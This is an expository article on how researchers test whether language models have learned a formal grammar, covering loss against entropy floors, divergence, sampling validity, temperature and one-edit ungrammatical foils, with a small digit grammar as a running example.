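# Generative and discriminative tests of whether a language model has learned a grammar

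## What the two tests ask of a language model

A language model is a program trained on examples to assign probabilities to sequences of symbols, usually words or pieces of words. A grammar is a set of rules that determines which sequences are well formed. Researchers have two basic ways to test whether a model has learned a grammar. A generative test measures how well the model produces grammatical sequences. A discriminative test measures whether the model separates grammatical sequences from ungrammatical ones, and is strictest when the two sequences being compared differ by a single edit.

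Most of the evidence comes from small artificial languages. Nobody has a complete grammar of English, so a test in English depends on human judgement about which sentences are acceptable. With an artificial language, the experimenter writes the grammar, so a computer can determine exactly whether any sentence follows it.

### Grammars, strings and a small example

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of these symbols, and a formal language is a finite or infinite set of strings. Every string over the alphabet is either in the language or outside it.

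A grammar defines such a set by rewriting. Start from one special symbol, by convention S, and apply rules that replace S and a few other placeholders until only symbols of the alphabet remain. Every string that the rules can reach in this way belongs to the language. The running example is a grammar small enough to check by hand:

- S → B C A or C A B
- A → 3 1 or 1 2 3
- B → 6 5 or 6 4 5
- C → 9 8 7 or 8 7

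The alphabet is the digits 1 to 9, which have no numerical meaning here. To derive the string 6 5 8 7 3 1, choose B C A for S. Replace B with 6 5, which leaves 6 5 C A. Replace C with 8 7 to get 6 5 8 7 A, and finally A with 3 1. That took four choices between two options each, so the language has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strings:

| S → B C A | S → C A B |
|---|---|
| 6 5 8 7 3 1 | 8 7 3 1 6 5 |
| 6 5 8 7 1 2 3 | 8 7 1 2 3 6 5 |
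| 6 5 9 8 7 3 1 | 9 8 7 3 1 6 5 |
| 6 5 9 8 7 1 2 3 | 9 8 7 1 2 3 6 5 |
| 6 4 5 8 7 3 1 | 8 7 3 1 6 4 5 |
| 6 4 5 8 7 1 2 3 | 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5 |
| 6 4 5 9 8 7 3 1 | 9 8 7 3 1 6 4 5 |
| 6 4 5 9 8 7 1 2 3 | 9 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5 |

Almost all strings are ungrammatical. Nine digits make 531,441 strings of length six, and only two of them are in the language. Most ungrammatical strings look nothing like a grammatical one, but some come very close. For example, removing the last symbol from 6 5 8 7 3 1 gives 6 5 8 7 3, which is outside the language because no rule turns A into a lone 3.

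A membership check decides such cases mechanically. A list is enough for a language of 16 strings. For a larger language, the check is a parser, which searches for a derivation, or an automaton, which reads the string from left to right and changes state at each symbol. Both are recognisers. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) defines a recogniser as any computational device that receives a string and either accepts or rejects it.

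The example becomes a probabilistic grammar once its rules have probabilities. A probabilistic grammar defines both a set of strings and a distribution over that set. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of the choices that derive it. If each choice has probability one half, each of the 16 strings has probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The strings are equally likely only because all the choices have the same probability. The example is a fragment of a larger grammar that Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught to large language models in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*.

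### How a language model scores a string

In formal terms a language model is a probability distribution over all the strings of an alphabet. In practice nearly all current models compute it one symbol at a time. Given the string so far, the model outputs a probability for each symbol that might come next, and also one for a special end symbol that means "stop here". Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string:

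P(s₁ … sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁) × P(end | s₁ … sₙ)

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, gives a small English example. If "The" has probability 0.04 as the first word, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and the string ends after "The best" with probability 0.22, then the probability of the string "The best" is 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

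A model that matched the example grammar perfectly would give 6 a probability of 1/2 as the first symbol of 6 5 8 7 3 1, with the other half split between 8 and 9. The 5 would also get 1/2, since a 4 could follow the 6 instead. The 8 and the 3 would each get 1/2, and the 7, the final 1 and the end symbol would be certain. The product is 1/16, which is the string's probability under the grammar. Researchers usually report the negative logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is lower when the probability is higher. With logarithms to base 2, the total loss on this string is 4 bits.

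The end symbol matters a good deal for grammar. Every symbol in the ungrammatical string 6 5 8 7 3 is allowed where it appears, and the only mistake is stopping after the 3. Without the end symbol, the perfect model would give this string a probability of 1/16, the same as 6 5 8 7 3 1. The mistake can show up only in P(end | 6 5 8 7 3), which is zero for the perfect model.

Stopping also matters for a purely mathematical reason. The course notes give the example of a bigram model over the letters a and b. It predicts each symbol only from the one before it, and only another b can follow a b. Its next-symbol probabilities add up to 1 at every step, yet all the finite strings together get only 1/3 of the probability. The other 2/3 goes to sequences that never end.

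### Three things "learned the grammar" can mean

A grammar accepts or rejects each string, while a language model assigns it a probability, which in practice is never exactly zero. Neural models usually compute their next-symbol probabilities with a function called softmax, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, as *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) points out. A string's probability is a product of these numbers, so it cannot be zero either. Even a very well trained model therefore gives some probability to both 6 5 8 7 3 and 9 9 9 9. Better training should not be expected to change this, because a model in real use has to cope with ungrammatical input, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) observes. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete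 and colleagues, 2024) calls the clash between a distribution and a set a "categorical mismatch". Anyone who wants to say that a model has learned a grammar must therefore first define what counts as learning it.

If learning a grammar means matching its set of strings, the model should accept the same strings as the grammar, so someone must supply a rule for turning probabilities into acceptance. The obvious rule is a threshold on the probability of the whole string. This can work for a language of 16 strings but not for an infinite one, because the probabilities of all strings add up to 1 and only finitely many strings can be above any fixed threshold. In an example from the course notes, the alphabet is the single letter a, and the model gives a string of n a's probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. With a threshold of 0.01, every string with more than five a's fails, although the model can produce all of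 them.

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) instead puts the threshold on each next-symbol probability. A string passes if every symbol, including the end symbol, has probability at least ε given the symbols before it. In this sense, the model generates a language if, for some ε, the strings that pass are exactly the strings of that language. This avoids the problem of length. As *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) notes of the same definition, the probability of a permitted next symbol does not have to shrink as strings grow, whereas the probability of a whole string does.

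In the example grammar, the least likely permitted step is an opening 8 or 9, which has probability 1/4. A model with the right probabilities, apart from a little leakage onto forbidden symbols, therefore passes with any ε between the leakage and 1/4. If ε is 0.3, none of the eight strings that open with 8 or 9 passes any longer. If ε is low enough, every string over the alphabet passes. The definition is exact, but the result depends partly on the choice of ε, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one model generates several languages at different values of ε.

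**Matching the probabilities.** *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) argues against using any threshold, because thresholds discard the probabilities that a language model is meant to provide. For example, a model could open with 6 nine times in ten, split the remaining tenth evenly between 8 and 9, and get every later choice right. It would produce exactly the 16 strings, but it would produce those in the left column of the table nine times as often as those in the right, whereas the grammar produces them equally often.

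The usual measure of such a gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write p for the grammar's distribution and q for the model's:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)], summed over all strings s

The divergence equals the model's average total loss on strings drawn from the grammar, minus the lowest average loss any model could reach. For the example grammar that minimum is 4 bits, and the lopsided model above averages about 4.74, so its divergence is 0.74 bits. Borenstein and colleagues argue for judging models this way. They generated 2,100 random probabilistic automata, sampled 20,000 strings for each dataset, trained about 15,000 neural language models, and estimated each model's divergence from its automaton.

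A model that matches the probabilities exactly also matches the set, but one that matches them closely, which is all that anyone gets in practice, may not. A model that puts 99% of its probability evenly on the 16 strings and 1% on other strings has a divergence of about 0.015 bits. That is far lower than the lopsided model's, even though the lopsided model never produces an ungrammatical string. The divergence would be the same whether that 1% went to near misses such as 6 5 8 7 3 or to gibberish, since strings with p(s) = 0 contribute nothing to the sum.

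**Using the grammar's structure.** The grammar lists strings and also assigns them structure. It groups 6 5 8 7 3 1 into a B, a C and an A, and linguists generally care more about the grouping than about the list. They distinguish weak generative capacity, the set of strings a grammar allows, from strong generative capacity, which also includes the structures it assigns to them. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* even claims that all work on syntax in formal linguistics seeks strong generative capacity. Ott (2017), in *Strong Generative Capacity and the Empirical Base of Linguistic Theory*, traces the field's move from weak to strong capacity and complains that linguists still treat judgements about strings as they did before.

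The strings alone cannot determine the structure. If we replace the first rule of the example with S → B D or C E, and add D → C A and E → A B, the grammar still generates the same 16 strings, each with probability 1/16, but the C and the A of 6 5 8 7 3 1 now form a unit. A model that had memorised the table would also match the set and the probabilities perfectly, even though nothing inside it corresponded to A, B or C.

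*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) raises a related objection to treating language models as recognisers at all: a probability comes with no parse tree. That is true of the score, but the network may still keep track of something like the tree in its internal states while computing the score.

### The two tests

In a generative test, the experimenter trains a model on some strings of the language and then measures how well it produces others. One way is to compute the model's loss on grammatical strings it has not seen, where lower is better. This mainly tests whether the model's probabilities match those of the language. Another way is to have the model write strings and run the membership check on each, which mainly tests whether it has learned which strings are in the language. Neither method involves ungrammatical strings unless the model writes one.

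In a discriminative test, the experimenter supplies ungrammatical strings, called foils, each of which must fail the membership check. The model scores both the grammatical strings and the foils, and the test measures whether the grammatical ones get lower loss. A common summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen foil, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the ordering counts, so foils can have probabilities above zero without lowering the AUC. The difficulty depends on edit distance, the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. It is easy to tell 6 5 8 7 3 1 from 9 9 9 9, but telling it from 6 5 8 7 3, at edit distance one, takes a model that has learned when an A is finished. Linguists apply the same idea to English with minimal pairs, each made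 up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in only one respect.

Here, "generative" and "discriminative" describe what the experimenter asks for at test time. In machine learning, they more often describe how a system learns. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) uses them that way: a discriminative learner finds a mapping from inputs to categories, using examples labeled with their categories, while a generative learner models the source that produced the examples. An ordinary language model trained only on grammatical strings is a generative learner, but the same weights can be used for both tests, sampling strings for the generative test and scoring them for the discriminative one.

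Butoi and colleagues train networks on strings labelled as in the language or not in it. Such a network outputs a single probability of acceptance after it has read the whole string. If it trained only on these labels, it has no next-symbol probabilities to sample from, so only a discriminative test applies. In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) call a network with one output at the end a classifier and a network with a prediction at every position an autoregressor. They study the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and prove that for some idealised versions of it, autoregressors can define languages that classifiers cannot.

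## Running the generative test: loss on unseen strings and checks on samples

A generative test needs a training set and a test set of strings from the same grammar, with no string in both. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, trained models on between 1 and 1,024 strings of a language and tested them on 1,024 others.

### Loss and its floor

With p for the grammar's probabilities and q for the model's, as before, the total loss on a string s, in bits, is

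L(s) = −log₂ q(s₁) − log₂ q(s₂ | s₁) − … − log₂ q(end | s₁ … sₙ)

and the test result is the average of L(s) over the test strings. This number means little until we know how low it could go. If the test strings are a fair sample from the grammar, the average approaches

average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q), where H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

H(p) is the entropy of the grammar and D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The equation comes from writing −log₂ q(s) as −log₂ p(s) + log₂ [p(s)/q(s)] and averaging both terms over strings. The divergence is never negative, so the expected loss can't be lower than the entropy. A model's measured loss can be lower only by chance, on a small test set. For the 16-string language the entropy is 4 bits, so if a model averages 4.3 bits, only 0.3 is due to the model's errors. The other 4 bits are unavoidable because no model can predict which string the grammar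 will produce.

For a larger grammar in which each string has only one derivation, the floor is a sum over the placeholders. Each placeholder contributes the entropy of its choice of rule, multiplied by the number of times an average string uses it. In the example, S, A, B and C each occur once and each choice is worth 1 bit. If strings can have several derivations, the experimenter needs a parser that adds up the derivations' probabilities to get p(s), and can then average −log₂ p(s) over a large sample. The test strings themselves are the best sample, because taking every training string out of the test set removes mostly common strings, so the floor for the remaining ones is somewhat above H(p).

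The lowest achievable loss depends on the rule probabilities as well as on the set of strings. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two grammars with nearly identical rules. In one, the placeholder B1 becomes 2 9 3, 9 6 1 or 1 8 6 with probability 1/3 each, which adds 1.58 bits to the minimum loss every time. In the other, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and the same choice adds 0.34 bits on average. A model trained on the second grammar will have a much lower loss even if it has learned the rules no better.

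Many papers report loss per symbol, and there is more than one way to compute it. One can divide the total loss on all strings by the total number of symbols, or divide within each string first and then average over strings, as Ghosh and colleagues do. One can also count the end symbol or leave it out. For the 16-string language, the four combinations give four different floors, in bits per symbol:

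| | End symbol counted | End symbol left out |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss divided by total symbols | 0.471 | 0.533 |
| Average within each string, then over strings | 0.476 | 0.541 |

None of these methods is wrong, but computing the loss one way and the floor another creates a false gap between them. Leaving out the end symbol also hides the model's mistakes about when to end a string.

### The best reachable perplexity in an English-like language

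Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the per-symbol loss, when the loss is calculated with logarithms to base 2. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely symbols. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity for ordinary English. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, avoided this problem by building a language that resembles English but has a known grammar. They extracted a probabilistic grammar with 54,497 words and 2.5 million rules from 500,000 software-parsed sentences in a corpus of books. They then used the grammar to generate 7.5 million sentences of 6 to 25 words and trained small transformers on them. Sentences could repeat within the training data or within the test data, because removing repeats would have changed the distribution, but no sentence appeared in both.

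Some of their models read from left to right, like the language models discussed so far. Others were masked models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For each kind they worked out from the grammar the best perplexity that any model could reach:

| Model | Kind | Perplexity | Best reachable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | left to right | 192.8 | 183.1 | 1.05 |
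| OPT | left to right | 194.2 | 183.1 | 1.06 |
| DeBERTa | masked | 71.1 | 63.9 | 1.11 |
| BERT | masked | 71.9 | 63.9 | 1.13 |

The left-to-right models came closer to the lowest perplexity possible on their task than the masked models did on theirs. The masked models had far lower perplexity, but their task is easier. The floor of 183.1 is less certain than its four digits suggest, because the algorithm was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema computed it on a sample of only 1,100 word probabilities.

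They also trained a GPT-2 of the same design on the original book sentences. Its perplexity was 115.0, much lower than 192.8, even though it had far less training data. This is probably because real sentences contain clues to the next word that the extracted grammar had lost. So a lower loss on one language than on another may only mean that the first language is more predictable.

### Comparing one model's loss with another's

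Ghosh and colleagues object to comparing absolute losses between models, even when the models learn the same language. They studied 18 pretrained models from six families, and point out that a model's loss also depends on its earlier training, its vocabulary and its random starting weights. Vocabulary matters because a pretrained model reads text as tokens, which may be characters, parts of words or whole words, and each family splits strings differently. If one model splits a string into six tokens and another into three, the loss per token is the total loss divided by six for the first model and by three for the second. Jumelet and Zuidema avoided this problem by using the same tokenizer for all their models.

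Another solution is to compare total loss per string with the known floor. A model at 4.2 bits is closer to the grammar's distribution than one at 4.5, however each splits the string into tokens. This answers only part of the objection, because the gap also includes errors that have nothing to do with grammar. Suppose a pretrained model has learned the order of the digits perfectly but at every step gives 10% of its probability to commas, spaces and other tokens outside the alphabet. This adds 0.15 bits to the loss at each step, and a string of the example language takes 8.5 steps on average, counting the end symbol. The gap is therefore 1.3 bits, although the model makes no mistake about which digit may follow which. The experimenter can remove this part of the gap by rescaling the probabilities at each step so that those of the permitted alphabet and the end symbol add up to 1.

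The objection is strongest for the comparison Ghosh and colleagues wanted to make between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while in-context learning leaves them unchanged and puts the example strings in the prompt. Because the two methods differ in both weights and input, a difference in loss does not show that one has learned the language better. A falling loss is also weak evidence that a model has learned the language, since Ghosh and colleagues found that loss falls on nearby ungrammatical strings too.

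### Dividing the gap among the parts of the grammar

A gap of 0.3 bits could come from one rule that the model has badly wrong or from small errors everywhere. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, proved that the divergence can be divided among the parts of the grammar. A part, which they call a subgrammar, is everything that can be derived from a given placeholder, such as the strings 3 1 and 1 2 3 from A. The probability of a string is a product over its positions, both for the grammar and for an ordinary language model, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions. Each term in the sum belongs to the part of the grammar that is being written out at that position. Adding up the terms for each part gives

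D(p ‖ q) = D_A + D_B + D_C

plus a term for any fixed symbols in the rules for S, of which the example has none. Each term on the right is an average over all the contexts in which that part can begin. The same division applies again to the parts of A, B and C, if they have any.

For example, suppose a model matches the grammar except that it writes A as 3 1 nine times in ten. Its divergence is 0.74 bits, all of it in D_A. If the model does this only when A comes at the end of the string, which happens in half the strings, D_A is 0.37 bits.

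Schulz and colleagues also give a simpler formula. If the model treats each part the same way wherever it occurs, we can compute the divergence for each part separately, weight it by how often the part occurs, and add up the results. This formula needs one more term when S has several rules. For example, the lopsided model that starts 90% of its strings with 6 generates every A, B and C with the right probabilities, so the weighted sum is zero. The model's whole divergence of 0.74 bits comes from the choice between the two rules for S.

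Recursion multiplies a model's errors. Suppose a grammar rewrites S as x with probability p, and as "(S and S)" otherwise. Each S produces 2(1 − p) new ones on average, so the derivation of a string contains 1/(2p − 1) of them on average. If the model makes the same small error at each S, its total divergence is proportional to this number, which is 1.25 when p is 0.9, 5 when p is 0.6, and grows without limit as p approaches 0.5. Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on this language at different values of p and saw the same kind of growth. In other experiments, they tracked the divergence for each part of the grammar during training. These divergences added up to the total throughout, and the models improved on all the parts at once instead of mastering the simple ones first.

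### Sampling strings and checking them

Checking strings that the model generates needs no floor. The experimenter draws symbols one at a time from the model's probabilities, each given the symbols before it, until the model produces the end symbol. The membership check then accepts or rejects each string, and the share accepted is the model's validity. With a large enough sample, this share approximates the total probability that the model gives to strings in the language.

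A model's divergence from the grammar sets a lower limit on its validity. Among models with validity v, the divergence is smallest, at log₂(1/v), when the model divides the probability v among the grammatical strings in the grammar's proportions. A model with a divergence of D bits therefore has a validity of at least 2⁻ᴰ. If the divergence is 0.3 bits, at least 81% of the model's samples are grammatical. High validity does not guarantee a low divergence. For example, a model that writes 6 5 8 7 3 1 every time has perfect validity but an enormous loss on the other 15 strings.

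The share of valid samples falls quickly with string length, since a single forbidden symbol makes the whole string ungrammatical. If a model puts 1% of its probability on forbidden symbols at every step, 92% of its eight-step strings are valid but only 8% of its 250-step strings. The number of samples also limits what the test can detect. If all n samples are valid, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so a thousand valid samples do not rule out an error in every 350 strings.

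The experimenter can also give the model the beginning of a new grammatical string and have it generate the rest. A model that generates whole strings may rarely or never produce the beginnings it cannot finish. For example, a model that starts every string with 6 can have perfect validity even if it cannot continue a string that starts with 9. When the beginnings come from the grammar, the test includes each one about as often as the grammar produces it.

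### Novelty, diversity and coverage

A model can achieve high validity by repeating its training data, so the next step is to count how many valid samples are new. In a large language, nearly all of them should be new. In a small one, the right share depends on how much of the language the training set contains. If the training set contains 12 of the 16 example strings, a perfect model will produce one of the other four in a quarter of its samples, while a model that has only memorised the training set will never produce them.

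Diversity measures how many different strings the model can write. In a small language we can count them, but random samples contain repeats. On average, twenty samples from the perfect model contain about 11.6 different strings, and it takes about 54 samples to see all 16. A fair comparison therefore counts the different strings in the same number of samples from the grammar.

When a language is too large to list, the birthday paradox can help estimate how many different strings the model generates. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. Similarly, n samples from N equally likely strings contain about n²/(2N) repeated pairs, and more if the strings are not equally likely. If there are no repeats, N is probably not much smaller than n².

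Diverse output can still miss parts of the language, or consist of nonsense. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, measure coverage with two quantities called precision and recall. In the simplest definition, precision is the probability that the model gives to strings the grammar can produce, which is the same as validity. Recall is the probability that the grammar gives to strings the model can produce. But a neural model gives every string some probability, so its recall by this definition is always 1. A finer version, which Verine and colleagues use, is

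recall at λ = Σ min[p(s), q(s)/λ], summed over all strings s

For recall, a string counts in full if the model gives it at least λ times its probability under the grammar, and in part if the model gives it less. The earlier model that opens with 6 nine times in ten gives the eight strings that open with 8 or 9 a fifth of their probability under the grammar. Its recall is therefore 0.6 at λ = 1, 0.7 at λ = 0.5, and 1 at any λ up to 0.2. Computing recall this way requires the grammar's probabilities, which an artificial language provides.

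Coverage can also mean the share of an automaton's states and transitions that the samples visit. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) measures this after turning a regular expression into the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings. A low score points to parts of the automaton that the model never reaches. A high score is less informative, because four well-chosen strings out of the 16 visit every state and transition of the example's automaton. A model could therefore get a full score without ever producing the other 12 combinations of choices.

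### Sampling temperature

Most software for generating text has a setting called temperature, which changes the model's probabilities before each draw. At temperature t, the software raises each next-symbol probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely symbols, and higher values make the probabilities more equal.

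Temperature can have a large effect on validity. Suppose that after an opening 6 the model gives 5 and 4 a probability of 0.495 each, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the seven other digits and the end symbol. The chance of an error at this step rises from 1% at temperature 1 to about 17% at temperature 2, and drops to about 0.003% at temperature 0.5. The model and its knowledge of the grammar are the same in all three cases.

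Lowering the temperature makes more samples valid but reduces how much of the language they cover. The perfect model gives an opening 6 a probability of 1/2, and 8 and 9 a probability of 1/4 each. At temperature 0.5 it opens with 6 two times in three. Near zero it almost always does, so the half of the language that opens with 8 or 9 disappears. At exactly zero the model always picks the most likely symbol and writes the same string every time. Raising the temperature does not reliably improve coverage. Verine and colleagues argue that a typical context permits only a few of the many symbols in the vocabulary, so flattening the probabilities mostly shifts probability to forbidden symbols. In a simplified case that they analysed mathematically, recall often rose a little with temperature, then dropped below its value at temperature 1.

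A test of what the model has learned should therefore sample at temperature 1, where the samples follow the model's learned probabilities. Results at lower temperatures are useful for someone who only needs valid output, but they are not comparable with results at temperature 1.

### Long strings from a hierarchical grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (May 2023) combined most of these measurements in one study. It used seven main grammars, each with seven levels. Each placeholder becomes two or three symbols of the next level, and the last level is the actual alphabet, which has only three symbols in the five hardest grammars. The strings are typically 200 to 300 symbols long and can reach 729. Because the same short sequence can come from many different placeholders, nobody can parse a string by looking at one small stretch at a time. The membership check has to use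 dynamic programming, which works out which placeholders could have produced each short stretch and combines the answers for longer and longer stretches.

The models were transformers the size of GPT-2 small, with 86 million parameters, trained on 4.9 billion symbols of newly generated strings. The hardest grammar, cfg3f, probably has more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so a test string almost certainly did not appear in the training data. The models generated more than 20,000 strings for each case at temperature 1, either from scratch or by continuing the first 50 symbols of a new string. Most of the strings obeyed the grammar, which at 250 symbols or more requires an average error rate well under 1% per symbol.

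Allen-Zhu and Li tested diversity by applying the birthday paradox to 20,000 valid samples. They parsed each sample and compared the sequences of placeholders at intermediate levels, because a model could produce different strings by repeating the same overall plan and varying only the details. For cfg3f they found no repeats between the first level and the fifth, and concluded that the model could produce at least 4 × 10⁸ such sequences, the square of 20,000. This bound is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because with 10⁸ equally likely sequences, 20,000 samples would still contain no repeats about one time in seven. The method also can't distinguish 10⁹ possibilities from 10⁸⁰. They also estimated entropy, which can measure diversity on that scale, and got 268 bits for the grammar and between 269 and 275 for the five kinds of model they trained.

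The comparison of distributions separated the models more clearly. For 20,000 strings from each grammar, they computed the divergence between the grammar's next-symbol probabilities and the model's, averaged over all positions, including the end. On cfg3f, the original GPT-2 design had a divergence of 0.00455 per symbol. A version that encodes the distance between symbols instead of their absolute positions had 0.00043. Over a string of 250 symbols, these add up to about 1.1 and 0.1, so the original design matches the grammar only loosely, while the other version matches it closely. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences between designs may be chance.

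A further experiment shows how much temperature can matter. It replaced each symbol of the given beginning with a random one 15% of the time and checked whether the model's continuation fitted the original beginning. At low temperatures, models trained on clean strings managed this only about 30% of the time, while models whose training data contained errors managed 60% to 82%, depending on the kind of error. At temperature 1, the models trained with errors made more mistakes when continuing corrupted beginnings, although they mostly completed correct beginnings correctly. They had learned both to write grammatically and to write with errors, and low temperature suppressed the errors.

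### Rare strings

Loss and random samples both weight each string by its probability, so neither tests a model well on strings that rarely occur. If a class of strings makes up a thousandth of the language and a model gives those strings a thousandth of the probability it should, the average loss rises by only 0.01 bits.

This problem was central to a dispute about a different kind of learner. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a system that searches for short computer programs to explain the strings it has seen. They reported success on many formal languages, often after fewer than ten example strings. For most languages, they took the 25 most probable strings of each candidate program and computed the share that occurred in the data. They then took the 25 most frequent strings in the data and computed the share that the program could produce.

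Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, objected that this tested the system on its training data and only on the most common strings. (This is Charles Yang, not the Yuan Yang who built the system.) They argued that a grammar could produce far too many or far too few strings and still pass if its top 25 were right. They ran the same evaluation on a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it, and it did well on several of the languages, sometimes better than the system under test. The evaluation also unfairly penalized the trigram model on one language, which it had learned perfectly, because it produced correct strings outside the top 25.

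Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, answered that the critics had tried only finite-state languages, which an automaton with a fixed number of states can recognise. They argued that a trigram model deserves a high score on such languages because it can represent them, and reported that the same measure gave it a low score on languages beyond finite-state power. That low score is a good defence against the charge that any model would pass. But the claim that a trigram model can represent finite-state languages is too sweeping. The 16-string language is finite-state, yet after 3 1 a trigram model cannot determine whether to end the string or continue with 6, so it will generate 6 5 8 7 3 1 6 5.

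The reply does not directly answer the complaint about rare strings. In a separate exchange, Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, called it uncontroversial to judge a learner by whether it gets the set of strings right. Kodner and colleagues could agree to that and still object that the top 25 strings are not the set. In the language where a string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, a model that can never write more than 24 a's gets a perfect score on the top 25 strings but misses infinitely many others. Loss and sampling would do little better here, because the missing strings come up about once in 33 million draws. The original paper reports that, for a small English-like grammar, the best candidate programs differed only on rare strings. For that grammar Yang and Piantadosi used the top 100 strings instead of 25, which still leaves rarer strings untested.

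A better remedy is to choose some test strings by length or depth instead of by probability. Schulz and colleagues did this with a small transformer that had reached a very low loss on a language of nested parentheses. They gave it two series of increasingly long and improbable beginnings of strings. The nesting depth stayed the same in the first series and increased at each step in the second. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same for every beginning. The model's error stayed low in the first series but grew with depth in the second.

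## Building ungrammatical strings one edit away from grammatical ones

The easiest way to make a foil is to draw symbols from the alphabet at random, but a model can reject most such strings without knowing the grammar. In the 16-string language, for example, no digit appears twice in the same string. A rule that accepts any string without a repeated digit ignores the order of the digits, yet it accepts all 16 grammatical strings and rejects 89% of random six-digit strings. On an equal mix of grammatical and random strings, it would be right 94% of the time.

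Random sampling also rarely produces ungrammatical strings that are one edit away from a grammatical one. Of the 531,439 ungrammatical strings of length six, only 127 are this close, or about one in 4,200. An experimenter who wants such foils therefore has to build them.

### One random edit and a membership check

The simplest method takes a grammatical string, inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol at random, and discards the result if a membership check shows that it is still grammatical. Any string that remains is exactly one edit away from a grammatical one.

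For 6 5 8 7 3 1 we can count every string that one edit can produce:

- Replacements: each of the 6 digits can become any of the 8 others, which gives 48 strings.
- Deletions: removing each digit in turn gives 6 strings.
- Insertions: there are 7 places to insert any of 9 digits, which makes 63 insertions. Six of them repeat a string, because putting an extra 5 just before the 5 has the same result as putting it just after. That leaves 57 strings.

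The string therefore has 111 neighbours. Two of them are grammatical: inserting a 4 after the 6 gives 6 4 5 8 7 3 1, and inserting a 9 before the 8 gives 6 5 9 8 7 3 1. The other 109 are foils.

The membership check removes only 2 strings out of 111 here, but it removes far more in some languages. One example is Parity, the language of all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Inserting or deleting a 0 leaves the number of 1s unchanged, so about a third of random single edits produce another grammatical string. Without the check, the experimenter would count these strings as foils and penalise a perfect model for accepting them.

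The 109 foils are harder to reject than random strings. The rule about repeated digits rejects only 66 of them, so its accuracy on an equal mix of grammatical strings and foils drops from 94% to 80%. But a foil can be one edit away and still be easy to reject. For example, replacing the 5 with a 9 gives 6 9 8 7 3 1, which the rule misses because no digit repeats. Even a bigram model could reject this string, because a 9 never follows a 6 in this language, and it could also reject most of the other foils that the rule misses.

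### Sampling pairs of strings exactly

Random editing gives the experimenter little control over which foils come out. For regular languages, another name for the finite-state ones, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *MLRegTest*, used an exact method instead. It combines three machines:

- A is an automaton that accepts the grammatical strings of one particular length, except those in the training and validation data.
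- T is a transducer, an automaton that reads one string and writes another. It can turn any string into any other string exactly one edit away.
- C is an automaton for the complement of the language, which is the set of all strings outside it.

Composing the machines means feeding the output of each into the next. Every complete path through the combined machine gives a grammatical string and an ungrammatical string one edit away from it. To make all paths equally likely, the method counts the complete paths that continue from each transition and chooses between transitions in proportion to these counts. In the example language, A accepts two strings of length six, 6 5 8 7 3 1 and 8 7 3 1 6 5. Each has 109 foils, so there are 218 pairs. If T has only one path for each pair, each pair is sampled with probability 1/218.

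Van der Poel and colleagues found that skipping the counting and choosing between the available transitions with equal probability distorts the sample badly. One of their languages has 64 symbols and contains every string with two a's in a row somewhere. If each step picks one of the 64 symbols at random, aa rarely turns up early. The automaton must then produce it near the end of the string, so nearly all the sampled strings end in aa. A model could do well on them just by checking the last two symbols.

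### Classifiers on random and one-edit foils

The MLRegTest benchmark contains 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes, which differ in the kinds of dependency between distant symbols that a recogniser has to track. The alphabets have 4, 16 or 64 symbols, and the languages' smallest automata have between 2 and 613 states.

For each language, van der Poel and colleagues trained four kinds of network on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, for a total of 21,600 networks. One kind was the transformer. The other three, the simple RNN, the LSTM and the GRU, were recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory. The LSTM and GRU also have components that control what the memory keeps. Half of the training strings were grammatical and half were random ungrammatical strings, all correctly labeled. Each network learned to classify whole strings as grammatical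 or ungrammatical.

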